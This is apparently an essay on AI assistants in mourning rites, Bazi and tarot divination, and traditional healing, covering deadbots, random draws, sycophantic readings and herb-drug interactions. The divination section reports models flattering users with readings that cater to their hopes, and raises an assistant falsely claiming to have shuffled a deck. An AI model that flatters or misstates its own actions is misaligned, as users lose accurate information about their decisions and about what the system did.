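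China Daily's *Mourners rely on AI to reconnect with lost relatives during Qingming Festival* (2025) describes a man in Tianjin who asked an avatar of his grandfather how things were "over there". The avatar replied that it was "playing chess and chatting with old friends". He may have treated this like an answer he had imagined himself, in which case it did no harm. But the program had gone beyond imitating his grandfather and made a claim about the afterlife that no photograph or recording could have supplied.

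Sparrow and Zhang expect families to put such imitations on home shrines, in place of a photograph or a tablet bearing the ancestor's name, and in virtual shrines for relatives who live far apart. They think this should worry Confucians. Remembering one's parents is part of filial piety, the respect that children owe them, and leaving this to a machine may weaken the virtue that the rite exists to express.

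Wang, a philosopher at Tsinghua University, is more hopeful. *From Personator Sacrifice to Digital Sacrifice* (Wang, 2026) points out that Confucian rites have changed their medium before. In early China a living person, the *shi* or personator, played the dead and received the offerings. Wooden tablets replaced the personator, and portraits later joined the tablets. The eleventh-century philosopher Cheng Yi objected that if a single hair in a portrait was wrong, the family was making offerings to someone else. Later Confucians accepted portraits anyway, and Wang thinks deadbots could also be accepted.

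Wang would confine deadbots to ceremonies, held at set times in an ancestral hall or its online equivalent. He thinks everyday use treats the dead as if they were still alive, which encourages dependence and lets a copy replace a unique person. The *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic, warns that making offerings too often becomes disrespectful and making them too seldom leads to forgetting. Wang prefers ceremonial use to proposals that deadbots should be temporary aids, because he thinks switching one off would feel like a second death.

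Wang's limit would probably reduce dependence, since few people become dependent on something they use a few times a year. But he would also let users choose how often to talk to the bot outside the core ceremony, which weakens that protection. The limit also doesn't stop the bot from making up statements, which an ancestral tablet can't do. An invented statement may carry more authority in an ancestral hall, in front of the whole family, than it would on a phone. Wang's argument also assumes that ancestral spirits can attach themselves to such a machine, though he thinks ritual limits would make sense even without spirits.

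### Imitation and the dead person's own words

When a family asks for an imitation of a dead relative, everyone involved can know it is a performance, as with the Krishna avatar. Claiming to pass on what the dead person actually said or thinks is different, and a court in Arizona has had to distinguish between the two.

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in 2021 after a confrontation at a traffic light. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI likeness of him read a statement written by his sister, Stacey Wales. The likeness said that Pelkey believed in forgiveness and that he and Horcasitas "probably could have been friends" in another life. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that the judge said he loved the video and felt it was genuine. He then sentenced Horcasitas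 to ten and a half years, a year more than prosecutors had requested.

The Arizona Court of Appeals threw out the sentence on 30 September 2026. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026), a lawyer's summary, explains that the genuine recordings in the video were acceptable, but the video also presented the sister's imagined statements as coming directly from the victim. Telling the court that AI had produced the video did not fix this. *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the state and the family had argued that the video clearly credited Wales and was no different from others that courts see.

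Wales told a Harvard panel that she left out anything she wasn't sure her brother would say and deliberately did not have him forgive Horcasitas (O'Grady, 2026, *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living*). The judge knew that the simulation was AI, yet he took from it what he called Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas. Kathleen Coleman, a classicist on the same panel, said that nobody is completely predictable, however sure a relative may be.

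Labeling a simulated relative "AI-generated" isn't enough when a decision depends on what the dead person thought. An assistant can write a birthday message in a dead father's style if his daughter asks for one. If she asks whether he ever forgave her for leaving home, it should stop imitating him, search the messages she uploaded and quote what he wrote, with the date. If the messages don't mention it, the assistant should say so. The same applies to disputes over a will and to instructions from the dead about marriage or money. An assistant imitating a dead relative should not invent shared memories. If a user shows it an old photograph while it is imitating their grandmother, it can ask what happened that day.

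Relatives may also disagree about a request made in the family's name. One sister may find the imitation comforting and another grotesque, and the dead person has usually not consented to it. China's top court recently said that close relatives can sue over an unauthorised digital likeness that harms a dead person's name, image or reputation, according to 中工网. The commentary largely leaves private mourning to the family and is much more critical of businesses that charge mourners to continue a conversation.

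Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that Chinese rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 forbid human-like AI services to foster emotional dependence or to act as virtual relatives for minors. Doubao closed its companion feature the same day and gave users three months to move their data to a sister app before permanent deletion. The rule against dependence may have caused the second death that Wang wanted to avoid for users who kept a simulated grandmother on Doubao and missed the notice.

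## Divination: how an assistant gives a reading and what readings do

Someone who asks an assistant for a reading wants it to perform the practice, unlike a family that lays its own ancestral table. In most traditions, the reader starts from the client's birth data or a chance draw, works out a chart or layout, interprets it for the client's question and then takes follow-up questions. An assistant can make mistakes at any of these steps, and a competent astrologer or tarot reader would recognise most of them.

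### Calculating a birth chart

The most popular system for AI fortune-telling in China is Bazi, or "eight characters". In *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found it in about two-thirds of the social media posts that named a method. The diviner converts the year, month, day and hour of a person's birth into four "pillars", each a pair of characters from a repeating cycle of 60 pairs. Each character belongs to one of five elements, such as wood or fire, and the diviner interprets the relations between them.

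The conversion is easy to get wrong. A woman born in Chengdu at 9.30 a.m. on 1 February 1990, for example, has the year pillar of the Snake. The Year of the Horse had begun at Lunar New Year, on 27 January, but the Bazi year normally changes around 4 February. China also uses Beijing time everywhere, although solar time in Chengdu is about an hour behind it. Some diviners correct for this and others don't. The correction would put her birth in an earlier two-hour period and give her a different hour pillar.

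A language model that writes out the pillars without doing the calendar arithmetic may produce a plausible but wrong chart. *Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes users who complained that DeepSeek, a popular Chinese model, had arranged their charts incorrectly. One said the reading was still misleading after they had corrected the chart.

Ordinary calendar software does the conversion reliably. An assistant should run it, show the user the pillars and say which conventions it followed. Tests of interpretation may skip this step. *BaziQA-Benchmark* (2026), for example, gives models a finished chart, so a good score doesn't show that a model can calculate one.

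### Drawing a card

Tarot readers draw from a shuffled deck of 78 cards. *Interpretive Cultures* (Prock, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 tarot readers who use AI. Four of them sometimes let the AI draw the cards because it was quicker than shuffling. One suspected that the draw "might not be as random as I would think it is".

A model with no outside source of chance probably can't draw a tarot card at random. It names a card the way it writes any other word, by following patterns in its training text. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports that models can describe a fair coin but produce biased results when asked to flip one. The same bias would distort an *I Ching* reading based on coin tosses. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models favour 42 when asked for a random number. Nobody seems to have published the same test for tarot, but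 a model would presumably favour famous cards such as Death.

The model also receives the question before it names a card, so a user who writes about a betrayal may be more likely to get the Three of Swords, which shows a pierced heart, than they would be with a shuffled deck. Prock and colleagues explain that divination deliberately removes any causal link between the question and the draw, and that this gives the result much of its authority. A card chosen to suit the question would disappoint both readers who think a higher force guides the shuffle and those who use a chance card as a prompt for reflection.

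The usual remedy is to have the model run a short program that generates random numbers, as *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) describes. This can fail because programmers often fix the "seed", the number from which a generator starts, and a program with a fixed seed would deal every user the same card. It is simpler for users to draw from their own deck. An assistant can speak honestly from within a practice, but it shouldn't write "I've shuffled the deck" if no shuffle took place, because that would be a false statement about what it did.

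### Interpreting the result

Li and Huang (2026), in *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules*, tested six models on 2,492 multiple-choice questions about Bazi. The models scored 71 to 86% on questions about the rules but 52 to 62% on cases, which supplied a chart and asked for an interpretation. They averaged 43% on cases about romance, 38% on family relations and 37% on career, where guessing would score 25%. Romance and career, two of the topics the models interpreted worst, were the two most common topics in the posts that Lin and colleagues collected.

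The exact scores are less reliable than the pattern. A DeepSeek model helped write and check the answer key, and there is no record of a full review by human experts. A company that employs one of the researchers funded the work. Li and Huang also removed about 500 questions, nearly all of which every model had answered correctly. Some answers marked wrong may follow a different school of Bazi, and the test does not measure whether readings come true.

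Interpretations can also favour what the user hopes to hear. Seventeen of the 20 people whom Lin and colleagues interviewed noticed that a model's answers catered to their tone and expectations. The answers typically included some difficulties, followed by assurances that these would soon pass. Two interviewees welcomed this because it gave them confidence, while two others wanted a neutral tone because they would have found it more credible.

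One of the tarot readers in Prock and colleagues' study asks ChatGPT for three different interpretations and considers each. This may help if the three really differ. An assistant can offer different interpretations without being asked, since human readers often disagree about what a card means.

Follow-up questions make flattery worse because users can ask for another reading. If half of all readings are favourable, someone who asks three times has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one she likes. A new chat is free, unlike a return visit to a human diviner, who charges for each session and may remember the last one.

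Some users repeat a question to test the model. Li and colleagues quote one who complained of "three tries, three different answers". Contradictory answers do count against the readings, because the same chart shouldn't imply opposite futures. But agreement is only weak evidence that the readings are right, since models trained on similar books will tend to give similar readings whether or not the books are right.

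### Why readings seem accurate

In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test, then handed each of them a supposedly individual description. The descriptions were identical, and he had taken most of the text from an astrology book. On average, the students rated their description's accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept a vague description that fits almost everyone as specific to oneself. Lin and colleagues give an example that would fit most people who consult a fortune-teller: "You may face some setbacks right now, but things will soon turn around."

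Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and remember evidence that supports what one already thinks. One woman told Li and colleagues that her boyfriend draws tarot cards and asks DeepSeek whether he has been caught breaking traffic rules. DeepSeek sometimes answered that the police might have seen him but were too lazy to write a ticket. If no ticket arrives, that answer seems as correct as "You're fine this time" would have. The couple thought the AI was "incredibly accurate".

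An assistant's reading can also seem accurate because it draws on what the user has already said. The assistant may store details from earlier conversations, so a user who mentioned a difficult boss in March could be told in May that her chart shows one. Many users also describe their situation in the request itself. Readings that seem accurate then spread further than those that don't, since few people post about a dull prediction that failed.

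### How people in China use AI readings

Lin and colleagues coded 1,045 posts from two Chinese platforms, Xiaohongshu (RedNote) and Weibo. About 61% of the posts were positive about AI fortune-telling and 6% were negative. Many people apparently enjoy the readings without fully believing them, since 36% of the posts expressed doubts about the credibility of AI fortune-telling and 28% expressed trust in it. The doubters often asked whether the model was just being nice.

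During the interviews, participants rated a belief or a planned decision from 0 to 100 before and after a new reading. Of the 17 who rated a belief, such as confidence that a journal would accept their paper, 11 became more confident, one became less confident and five didn't change. Two of those five had started at 100, the maximum. The average change, regardless of direction, was 9.5 points.

Lin and colleagues conclude that readings affect the timing of decisions more than their direction. One woman considering resigning stayed in her job after a model advised her not to leave in 2025. Another interviewee postponed a competition, and a third suspended investments. The distinction is reasonable but may understate the effect, because another year in a miserable job is a significant outcome and timing matters most in some medical decisions.

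Li and colleagues studied 232 Xiaohongshu posts and 23,340 comments about using DeepSeek for divination, and interviewed 26 users and six professional diviners. About 43% of comments leaned towards belief, 18% leaned towards disbelief, and the rest were neutral or unclear. A DeepSeek model classified most of the comments, and its agreement with human coders was only moderate to substantial.

Refining prompts was the most distinctive habit in these discussions. For most topics, between 10 and 25% of comments asked for a prompt or offered one. People told the model to act as a Bazi master, combined several traditions in one request and reported the results. Refining prompts gives users some control, but it also lets them blame a wrong prediction on the prompt rather than on the practice, much as Azande blamed a failed oracle on the wrong poison.

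The diviners objected mainly that models miscalculate charts, and that even a perfect model would lack the "spiritual ability" or "energy" of a gifted human. Their objections call for some caution because they sell a competing service, and in the comments some self-described diviners dismissed DeepSeek while advertising their own readings. But anyone with a calendar can confirm the objection about charts. The objection about energy matters for how an assistant describes itself. It can accurately say "I can apply the written rules of Bazi", but if it says "I am a Bazi master", it claims to be something that many practitioners think a program can't be.

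Neither study shows how common AI fortune-telling is or whether it leaves people better off. Both relied on people who already use or discuss it, and most interviewees were young women. Lin and colleagues measured confidence before and after a single session without a comparison group, so talking to a friend might have had the same effect. Interviewees described past decisions from memory, and neither team systematically checked predictions against later events.

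### Whether astrology predicts anything

The physicist Shawn Carlson published the best-known test of astrology in *Nature* in 1985. He recruited 28 astrologers respected by their peers and took advice from astrologers on the design. For each volunteer, an astrologer received a birth chart and three personality profiles from a standard questionnaire, one of which was the volunteer's. The astrologers expected to choose the right profile at least half the time. They chose it in 40 of 116 cases, or 34%, when guessing would give 33%. Volunteers who tried to pick their own astrological description from three also did no better than chance.

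Critics pointed out that the volunteers couldn't reliably recognise their own questionnaire profiles either, so perhaps nobody should have expected astrologers to match them. In 2009 the psychologist Suitbert Ertel reanalysed the data, including the astrologers' second choices and their ratings of how well each profile fitted. He found a slight effect in the astrologers' favour, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. An effect that small needs a new experiment to support it, because he designed the analysis after the results were known.

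Later experiments have not provided that support. In 1990, John McGrew and Richard McFall gave six astrologers much richer material, including photographs and life histories, to match with 23 birth charts. The astrologers did no better than chance and hardly agreed with one another. In India, Jayant Narlikar and colleagues asked astrologers to tell the charts of academically gifted children from those of children with intellectual disabilities. The 27 who responded got slightly fewer than half right on average.

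In 2024, the research group Clearer Thinking gave more than 150 astrologers detailed facts about 12 people and asked them to choose each person's chart from five. They averaged just under 2.5 correct answers, compared with the 2.4 expected from guessing.

Comparable tests of Bazi are hard to find, so the case against it is less direct. One problem is that everyone born in the same two-hour period, roughly 30,000 babies worldwide, shares a chart. Diviners can reasonably reply that family, place and effort also shape a life, but that makes it harder to defend predicting a divorce from the chart alone. If a user asks whether Bazi works, an assistant can say that there is no good evidence that it predicts events and that similar systems have failed careful tests.

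### What else divination may do

Divination might be useful even if it predicts nothing. The sociologist Omar Khayyam Moore argued this in 1957 about the Naskapi, caribou hunters in Labrador. When food was short, they heated a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks and burnt spots as a map of where to hunt. Hunters who rely on experience tend to return to places where they have succeeded, and the animals may learn to avoid those places. The cracks did not depend on where earlier hunts had succeeded, so Moore suggested that following them made the Naskapi's movements harder for caribou to anticipate.

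Moore's idea is ingenious, but he didn't show that hunters who followed the bones caught more. Diviners also had to interpret the marks, so their own preferences could affect the reading. And randomness helps mainly when being predictable is a disadvantage. A woman deciding whether to leave her husband isn't trying to outwit anyone, so a random answer wouldn't help her in that way.

Chance can also make a decision look impartial. Prock and colleagues cite the anthropologist Michael Dove's work on the Kantu' of Borneo, who take omens from the behaviour of wild birds. The birds are outside human control, so nobody can be accused of arranging the answer.

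The anthropologists Ze Hong and Joseph Henrich argued in 2021 that such benefits don't explain why people consult diviners. Clients want information, and the side benefits depend on clients believing they have received it. A hunter who thought the cracks were meaningless would have no reason to follow them into an unpromising valley. Hong and Henrich used a mathematical model to show how people can overrate a method of divination. People may start with a strong belief in it, hear about too few of its failures, or see others using it and assume that those users trust it. That assumption could easily mislead people on Xiaohongshu, where someone who tries a viral prompt as a joke looks much like a believer.

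Their argument works best for benefits that require people to obey the diviner. Other benefits don't seem to require belief. One student told Li and colleagues that readings made her less anxious about an entrance exam, though she didn't "really believe in it". *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which people's reactions to a coin toss revealed what they already wanted. Someone who feels disappointed when the coin comes up "stay" has learned that she wanted to leave, even though she knows it is only a coin. An assistant can offer this benefit without claiming to predict anything.

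### The assistant as an oracle

Anthropologist Webb Keane and AI researcher Ambuj Tewari argue in Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026) that people see AI as an authority partly because nobody can follow how it reaches an answer. They compare it with the Ram Shalaka, a Hindu oracle in which a person touches a random square in a 15-by-15 grid and a fixed counting procedure leads from there to a verse of scripture. Nobody can explain how the square relates to the question, and they think this mystery makes the verse more convincing.

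A language model also lacks the grid's impartiality. Its answer depends on the user's wording, on training that rewards agreeable replies and on the operator's instructions. Users can't see how these affect the answer, so they may think the model is as impartial as the grid.

AI's friendliness may contribute at least as much to its authority as its opacity does. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants who described AI in warmer terms were more likely to ask it for a judgment or decision about their lives. The users in Li and colleagues' study rewrote prompts, compared models and treated a bad reading as a technical fault, which people would be unlikely to do if they saw AI as an inscrutable power.

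Cheng and colleagues call such requests oracle use, whether or not they involve divination. The term covers "Am I being unreasonable?" but not "What might other people think about this?" In chat histories donated by 52 American users, the odds that a personal question took the oracle form rose by about 40% a year. A larger public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 showed no overall rise, so the trend may be limited to people who already bring personal questions to AI. After seeing an analysis of their own chats, 19 of the 52 said they intended to reduce their oracle use.

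The same distinction is useful for readings. An assistant that says "The Tower means you should leave him" tells the user what to decide. It would be equally faithful to tarot if it gave her a question to think about, such as "Readers often connect the Tower with a sudden break, so is there something you've been expecting to collapse?"

### Rules for readings with high stakes

Most readings need few precautions. Someone who draws a card for fun mainly needs a real draw and an interesting interpretation. The assistant should take more care when the user might act on the answer or live in fear of it. In those cases, it should say once, plainly, that the reading can't predict what will happen, and help with the problem behind the question.

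| Question | Reply to avoid | Better reply |
|---|---|---|
| "When will my father die?" | A year, or a "dangerous period" | Says that no chart can show this, asks whether he is ill and offers to help prepare questions for his doctor |
| "An app said my husband and I are destined to divorce. What should I do?" | "You will separate in 2028" or "Your marriage is safe" | Explains what the sign means in Bazi, says that it settles nothing and asks how things are at home |
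| "Is this a lucky month to invest my savings?" | "Yes, wealth is coming" | Describes the traditional reading if she wants it, advises her not to invest on that basis and asks what she can afford to lose |
| "I have chest pain. Can you draw a card to see if it's serious?" | A card | Declines to draw and tells him to get emergency help |

**Death.** Many professional readers refuse to predict deaths, so an assistant that declines is following a custom of the trade. A prediction could cause years of dread. It might also shorten the person's life, though the evidence conflicts. In 1993, David Phillips and colleagues reported that Chinese Americans died 1.3 to 4.9 years earlier than expected if they had a combination of birth year and disease that Chinese astrology considers ill-fated. White Californians showed no such pattern. The economist Gary Smith examined a fuller set of records in 2006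 and didn't find the effect. If a user asks about the date of her own death, the assistant should also consider whether she is thinking of suicide, and ask her directly if anything suggests it.

When someone asks for a reading about divorce, a comforting answer can be as dangerous as a gloomy one. A woman whose husband hits her may stay with him because a reading of her chart predicts a happy marriage, so the assistant should set the chart aside and talk about her safety. The assistant also shouldn't infer an affair from the husband's date of birth, because he isn't there to answer and may not have agreed to share his details. *Spiritual Chatbots in Uncertain Times* raises the same problem about services that analyse messages from a user's former partner.

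Lin and colleagues cite research by Tan, Van Prooijen and van Lange, who found in 2022 that favourable fortunes made men take greater financial risks. An assistant shouldn't suggest that a lucky hour improves the odds in a lottery or a paid draw in a video game. Operators have a conflict of interest if they use an app to tell people their chart shows bad luck and then sell them the cure, and the assistant shouldn't help with this.

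**Health.** A reading should neither diagnose an illness nor rule one out. One of Lin and colleagues' interviewees was warned to "pay attention to your kidneys" and resolved to go to bed earlier, which did no harm. But someone with swollen ankles who got the same warning might need a blood test. The assistant can be more flexible about timing. If a family wants an auspicious date for an operation, it can help them choose among dates that the surgeon already considers safe, but it shouldn't help them look for a later one.

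Users who keep asking the same question also need a limit. The *I Ching* has a passage where the oracle answers a first question but refuses someone who asks again and again. An assistant can mention this when a user wants a third reading about the same marriage, and ask her which answer she was hoping for.

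## Traditional healing: separating meaning, benefit and danger

A herb acts on the body whatever the person taking it believes, whereas a tarot card can hurt someone only through what she believes or decides because of it. An assistant therefore needs to know more before it answers a question about a remedy. A single verdict is rarely enough, because a healing claim usually combines four claims that can each be true or false separately. The table separates the claims a woman might make about a tonic her healer gave her for high blood pressure.

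| Part | What she might say | What evidence bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "Taking it makes me feel my family is looking after me" | Her own account |
| How it works | "It cools the heat in my blood" | Texts and healers, for what the tradition holds; laboratory work, for what the herb does in the body |
| Benefit | "It lowers my blood pressure" | Trials that compare people who take it with similar people who don't |
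| Safety | "It's natural, so it can't hurt me" | Chemical tests of the product, reports of injuries and long follow-up |

Good evidence about one aspect of a remedy, such as its benefit, may be little help in judging another, such as its danger. If a trial gives a tonic to 300 people and none of them develops liver failure, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 100. That trial might be large enough to show that the tonic lowers blood pressure but far too small to show that it is safe.

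A treatment that means something to a patient can also bring relief without improving the illness itself. In 2011, Michael Wechsler and colleagues gave 39 people with asthma four treatments on different days: a drug inhaler, a dummy inhaler, sham acupuncture and no treatment. The drug improved a standard measure of lung function by 20%, compared with about 7% for each of the other three. But the patients reported nearly as much relief from the dummy inhaler and the sham acupuncture as from the drug, and about half as much from no treatment. Someone who says that a healer's rite eased her breathing may therefore be right about how she feels and still need her inhaler.

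### Artemisinin, aristolochic acid and lead

Artemisinin is the best-known drug to come out of Chinese medicine. In 1969 the chemist Tu Youyou joined a secret Chinese military project to find a treatment for malaria. By her own account, her team collected more than 2,000 traditional recipes and tested about 380 extracts from some 200 herbs on infected mice. Extracts of *qinghao*, or sweet wormwood, worked only sometimes. Tu then reread a fourth-century handbook in which Ge Hong recommended soaking the herb in water, wringing it out and drinking the juice. Most recipes call for boiling the herbs, so she suspected heat was destroying the active ingredient. She switched to a low-temperature extraction with ether, and in October 1971 the new extract cleared the parasites from every mouse.

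The handbook was right that the herb helps with certain fevers, and it contained a clue about how to prepare it. That doesn't support the traditional explanation of why the herb works, and most of the other herbs on Tu's list did not lead to a treatment. The drug's success also doesn't show that wormwood tea cures malaria. WHO advises against the tea because its artemisinin content is low and varies, so it may leave some parasites alive and encourage resistance to the drug.

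A harmful remedy can seem safe for a long time. One example is aristolochic acid, which occurs in birthwort plants. In the early 1990s, doctors in Brussels noticed kidney failure in young women who had taken slimming pills from the same clinic. The pills should have contained the herb *han fang ji*, but a supplier had substituted *guang fang ji*, a birthwort with a similar name. About 100 women developed kidney disease. In 2000, Joëlle Nortier and colleagues reported that 18 of the 39 women who had their failed kidneys and ureters removed as a precaution already had cancer of the urinary tract. The WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer classes aristolochic acid as a cause of cancer in humans.

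The Belgian cases involved a mix-up and a use that wasn't traditional, but in Taiwan about a third of a large random sample of insured people received prescriptions between 1997 and 2003 for herbs that contained or may have contained the acid. Centuries of use are reasonable evidence that a herb doesn't kill within a day, but poor evidence that it doesn't cause cancer years later, since neither the healer nor the patient has much reason to connect the cancer to the herb.

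Some Ayurvedic products contain lead, mercury or arsenic. Robert Saper and colleagues bought 193 Ayurvedic products online and reported in 2008 that 21% had detectable amounts of at least one of these metals. Products made in the United States were no less likely to contain them than those made in India. The share was 41% for *rasa shastra* medicines, to which makers deliberately add metals, minerals or gems, and 17% for the rest. Practitioners of rasa shastra hold that the traditional processing makes the metals harmless, a safety claim that blood tests can help check. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention described six pregnant women in New York City with lead poisoning who had taken Ayurvedic medicines. Their blood lead ranged from 16 to 64 micrograms per decilitre, and the American threshold for follow-up in pregnancy was then 5.

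Advice to "buy from a reputable maker" might help with accidental contamination, but not when the maker adds metal on purpose, as in rasa shastra medicines. An assistant should ask for the product's exact name and ingredients. It should recommend a blood lead test for anyone who has been taking a rasa shastra medicine, and urge a pregnant woman to stop taking it and get tested promptly.

### Replacing treatment and adding to it

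A remedy that is harmless in itself can lead to death if someone takes it instead of a treatment that works. The best-known figures come from Skyler Johnson and colleagues at Yale, who published two analyses of an American cancer registry in 2018. The first, which appeared online in 2017, covered people who replaced conventional treatment altogether. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Forgoing Conventional Cancer Treatments for Alternative Medicine Increases Risk of Death*, the researchers found 281 such patients among 1.68 million with breast, prostate, lung or colorectal cancer that had not spread to distant organs. They matched nearly all of them with similar patients who had received surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy or hormone therapy.

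Overall, the patients who used only alternative medicine died at 2.5 times the rate of the others, according to the abstract on theMednet, a website for doctors. The ratio was 5.7 for breast cancer, 4.6 for colorectal cancer and 2.2 for lung cancer. Death rates did not differ among men with prostate cancer, probably because early prostate cancer often grows so slowly that many men live for years without treatment. An assistant that quoted the overall figure to a man with early prostate cancer would frighten him with a higher risk that wasn't seen in men with his disease.

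The second analysis covered 258 patients who received at least one conventional treatment and also used an unproven one. They died at about twice the rate of patients who used only conventional medicine. But 34% had refused recommended chemotherapy, compared with 3% of the others, and 53% had refused radiotherapy, compared with 2%. Once Johnson and colleagues accounted for refusals and delays, the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant, so the added remedies may have done little harm themselves.

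A larger analysis of the same registry found a similar pattern. *Use of Complementary and Alternative Medicine in the Management of Breast Cancer* (Ayoade, Caturegli and colleagues, 2026) compared about 2.1 million women who had only conventional treatment with 273 who used only alternative medicine and 568 who combined the two. After adjustment for age, stage and other factors, the death rate in the alternative-only group was 3.7 times that in the conventional-only group, about the same as for women who had no treatment (3.5 times). In the combined group it was 1.45 times as high. Among women with stage I cancer, 35% of the combined group had radiotherapy, compared with 62% of the conventional-only group. The paper uses "traditional therapy" to mean surgery, chemotherapy and other conventional treatment, so an assistant that skimmed it could report its conclusion backwards.

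Jeitler and Cramer (2026), in *When "CAM" is not CAM*, object that the registry records only treatment by "nonmedical personnel", a tiny part of what people mean by complementary medicine. They cite a national survey in which 44% of people with breast cancer reported using some complementary approach, while only about 2% of all recent cancer patients used one to treat the cancer itself. They add that the analysis leaves out tumour biology and that the cancer's stage was missing for more than a third of the women. They are right about the distinction, though both work at a centre for integrative medicine and so have an interest in it. The registry can't show that massage or acupuncture harms a woman who also gets all her recommended treatment. They agree that replacing that treatment is a serious concern.

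If a user says she is taking herbs "alongside" her cancer treatment, the assistant should ask whether she has skipped, delayed or stopped anything her doctors recommended. That question probably matters more than which herbs she takes, though some herbs interfere with chemotherapy.

### WHO's strategy and its critics

WHO aims to bring traditional medicine into health systems without lowering standards of evidence. Its member states agreed on a new strategy on 26 May 2025, according to WHO's *Traditional medicine takes centre stage* (2025). WHO's *Global traditional medicine strategy 2025-2034* lists four objectives: strengthen the evidence, ensure safety through regulation, integrate traditional medicine into health systems, and make greater use of its value outside health care. The strategy covers both codified systems, which have written texts and formal training, and uncodified ones.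 The decision WHO put to its board asks for progress reports in 2030 and 2034.

Supporters welcomed the WHO's new global strategy on traditional medicine. Iran called it "a visionary yet realistic roadmap", according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO's Big Push to Integrate Traditional Medicine into Global Healthcare Framework* (2025). But Devex's *WHO adopts new global strategy on traditional medicine* describes deep divisions over how to balance respect for cultures with scientific rigour, and says the final text was an attempt to satisfy both sides.

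Sceptics can object that the strategy pursues evidence and integration at the same time, so a government could open herbal clinics before running the trials. When WHO added a chapter of traditional diagnoses to its International Classification of Diseases in 2019, European science academies similarly warned that patients might take it as an endorsement. WHO replied that the chapter was for counting cases and did not endorse the validity or effectiveness of any practice. Defenders of the strategy can point out that it promises access only to "safe, effective" traditional medicine, but the research needed to identify which practices qualify is often missing.

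People who practise uncodified traditions complain that trials are expensive and that few companies will pay to test a plant they can't patent. A healer with no written texts and no university behind her may therefore wait decades for evidence that a drug company could produce in five years. This is a good argument for publicly funding trials, but it doesn't make an untested remedy any safer. An assistant shouldn't cite WHO's support for traditional medicine as a reason to trust a particular remedy.

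### Kleinman's questions

Many patients hide what they take because they expect doctors to dismiss it, according to Jeffrey White, who directed the National Cancer Institute's office for complementary medicine. In 1978 the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman, with Leon Eisenberg and Byron Good, published questions that help patients talk about what they might otherwise hide. The three distinguished disease, which is what has gone wrong in the body, from illness, which is how the patient experiences and understands it.

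A clinician using Kleinman's questions asks the patient what she thinks caused the problem and why it started when it did. The clinician also asks what the sickness does to her, how severe it is and how long she thinks it will last. Other questions cover what treatment she thinks she should have, what she most hopes it will achieve, what problems the sickness has caused and what she fears most about it. She doesn't have to defend her answers, and the questions work equally well whether she blames a spirit or salt.

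Kleinman later worried that doctors were using such questions as a checklist for finding out what people from a patient's culture believe. In 2006 he and Peter Benson described a Mexican man in California who was not bringing his HIV-positive son to the clinic regularly. The staff assumed that he had a different cultural understanding of the disease and called in an anthropologist, but he understood HIV very well. He was a poorly paid bus driver who often worked late shifts and had no time to get to the clinic. An assistant could make the same mistake by asking a Mexican user about folk beliefs when it should have asked about practical obstacles such as work hours.

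Eight questions in a row would also feel like an interrogation. In most conversations one or two are enough, such as "What do you think is causing it?" or "What are you hoping this will do for you?"

### A family soup and a blood thinner

Suppose a man in Penang takes warfarin for a mechanical heart valve. He writes to an assistant in Chinese: "My sister is making me our mother's *danggui* and mutton soup because I need to build up my blood. Can I have it?" Families often cook danggui, the root of a Chinese angelica, with mutton and ginger in winter.

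Warfarin slows clotting, and there is little room for error in the dose. Clinics check the dose with a blood test that measures the INR. If the INR is too high, the patient may bleed, possibly into the brain. If it is too low, a clot may form on the heart valve and cause a stroke.

There is weak evidence that the soup poses a risk. *Interaction Between Chinese Medicine and Warfarin* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that combining warfarin with Chinese medicines has led to unstable INRs and bleeding. The usual reference for danggui is a 1999 report of one woman whose INR more than doubled after she took it for four weeks. Randomised trials are scarce. *A systematic review of the pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic interactions of herbal medicine* (Choi, Oh and Jerng, 2017) found only nine trials of any herb with warfarin, most of low quality.

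The ginger is even harder to judge. *The Effect of Ginger (Zingiber officinale) on Platelet Aggregation* describes a study that followed 171 people on warfarin for 16 weeks. Those who took ginger had about three times the odds of reporting a bleed, mostly bruises and nosebleeds, but ginger was not linked to abnormal INRs. *Updates on the Clinical Evidenced Herb-Warfarin Interactions* describes a small trial in which ginger capsules didn't change the effect of a dose of warfarin in healthy volunteers. Other remedies may lower the INR. *Radix Puerariae lobatae (Gegen) suppresses the anticoagulation effect of warfarin* reports that kudzu root, another common soup ingredient, weakened the drug in rats. An assistant therefore can't assume that every herb makes bleeding more likely.

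The assistant should advise caution before it asks for details, because missing a bowl of soup would do the man little harm and a stroke could kill him. It should not tell him that the soup will make him bleed or that it is fine. He should get the same warning as an English speaker. The assistant could reply, in Chinese: "I'd hold off on the danggui until you've spoken to your warfarin clinic, because it may make the drug stronger and cause bleeding. It's important to keep taking your warfarin as prescribed. Have you already had any of the soup, and have you noticed any bleeding?"

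If he has black stools, red or brown urine, a nosebleed that won't stop, a sudden severe headache or a recent blow to the head, he needs emergency care. Otherwise the assistant can ask what else is in the soup, how often he has it, what his last INR was and whether he takes other remedies. If he has been drinking the soup every week for years, the clinic may have set his dose while he was already drinking it. Stopping suddenly could then lower his INR, so he should call the clinic before he changes anything.

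The assistant should also give him the herb's name in Chinese characters, in Latin (*Angelica sinensis*) and as "dong quai", the name many English-language references use, so that he can show it to a pharmacist. The Korean name *danggwi* usually refers to a different species of angelica. The women in Brussels fell ill after a similar confusion over herb names.

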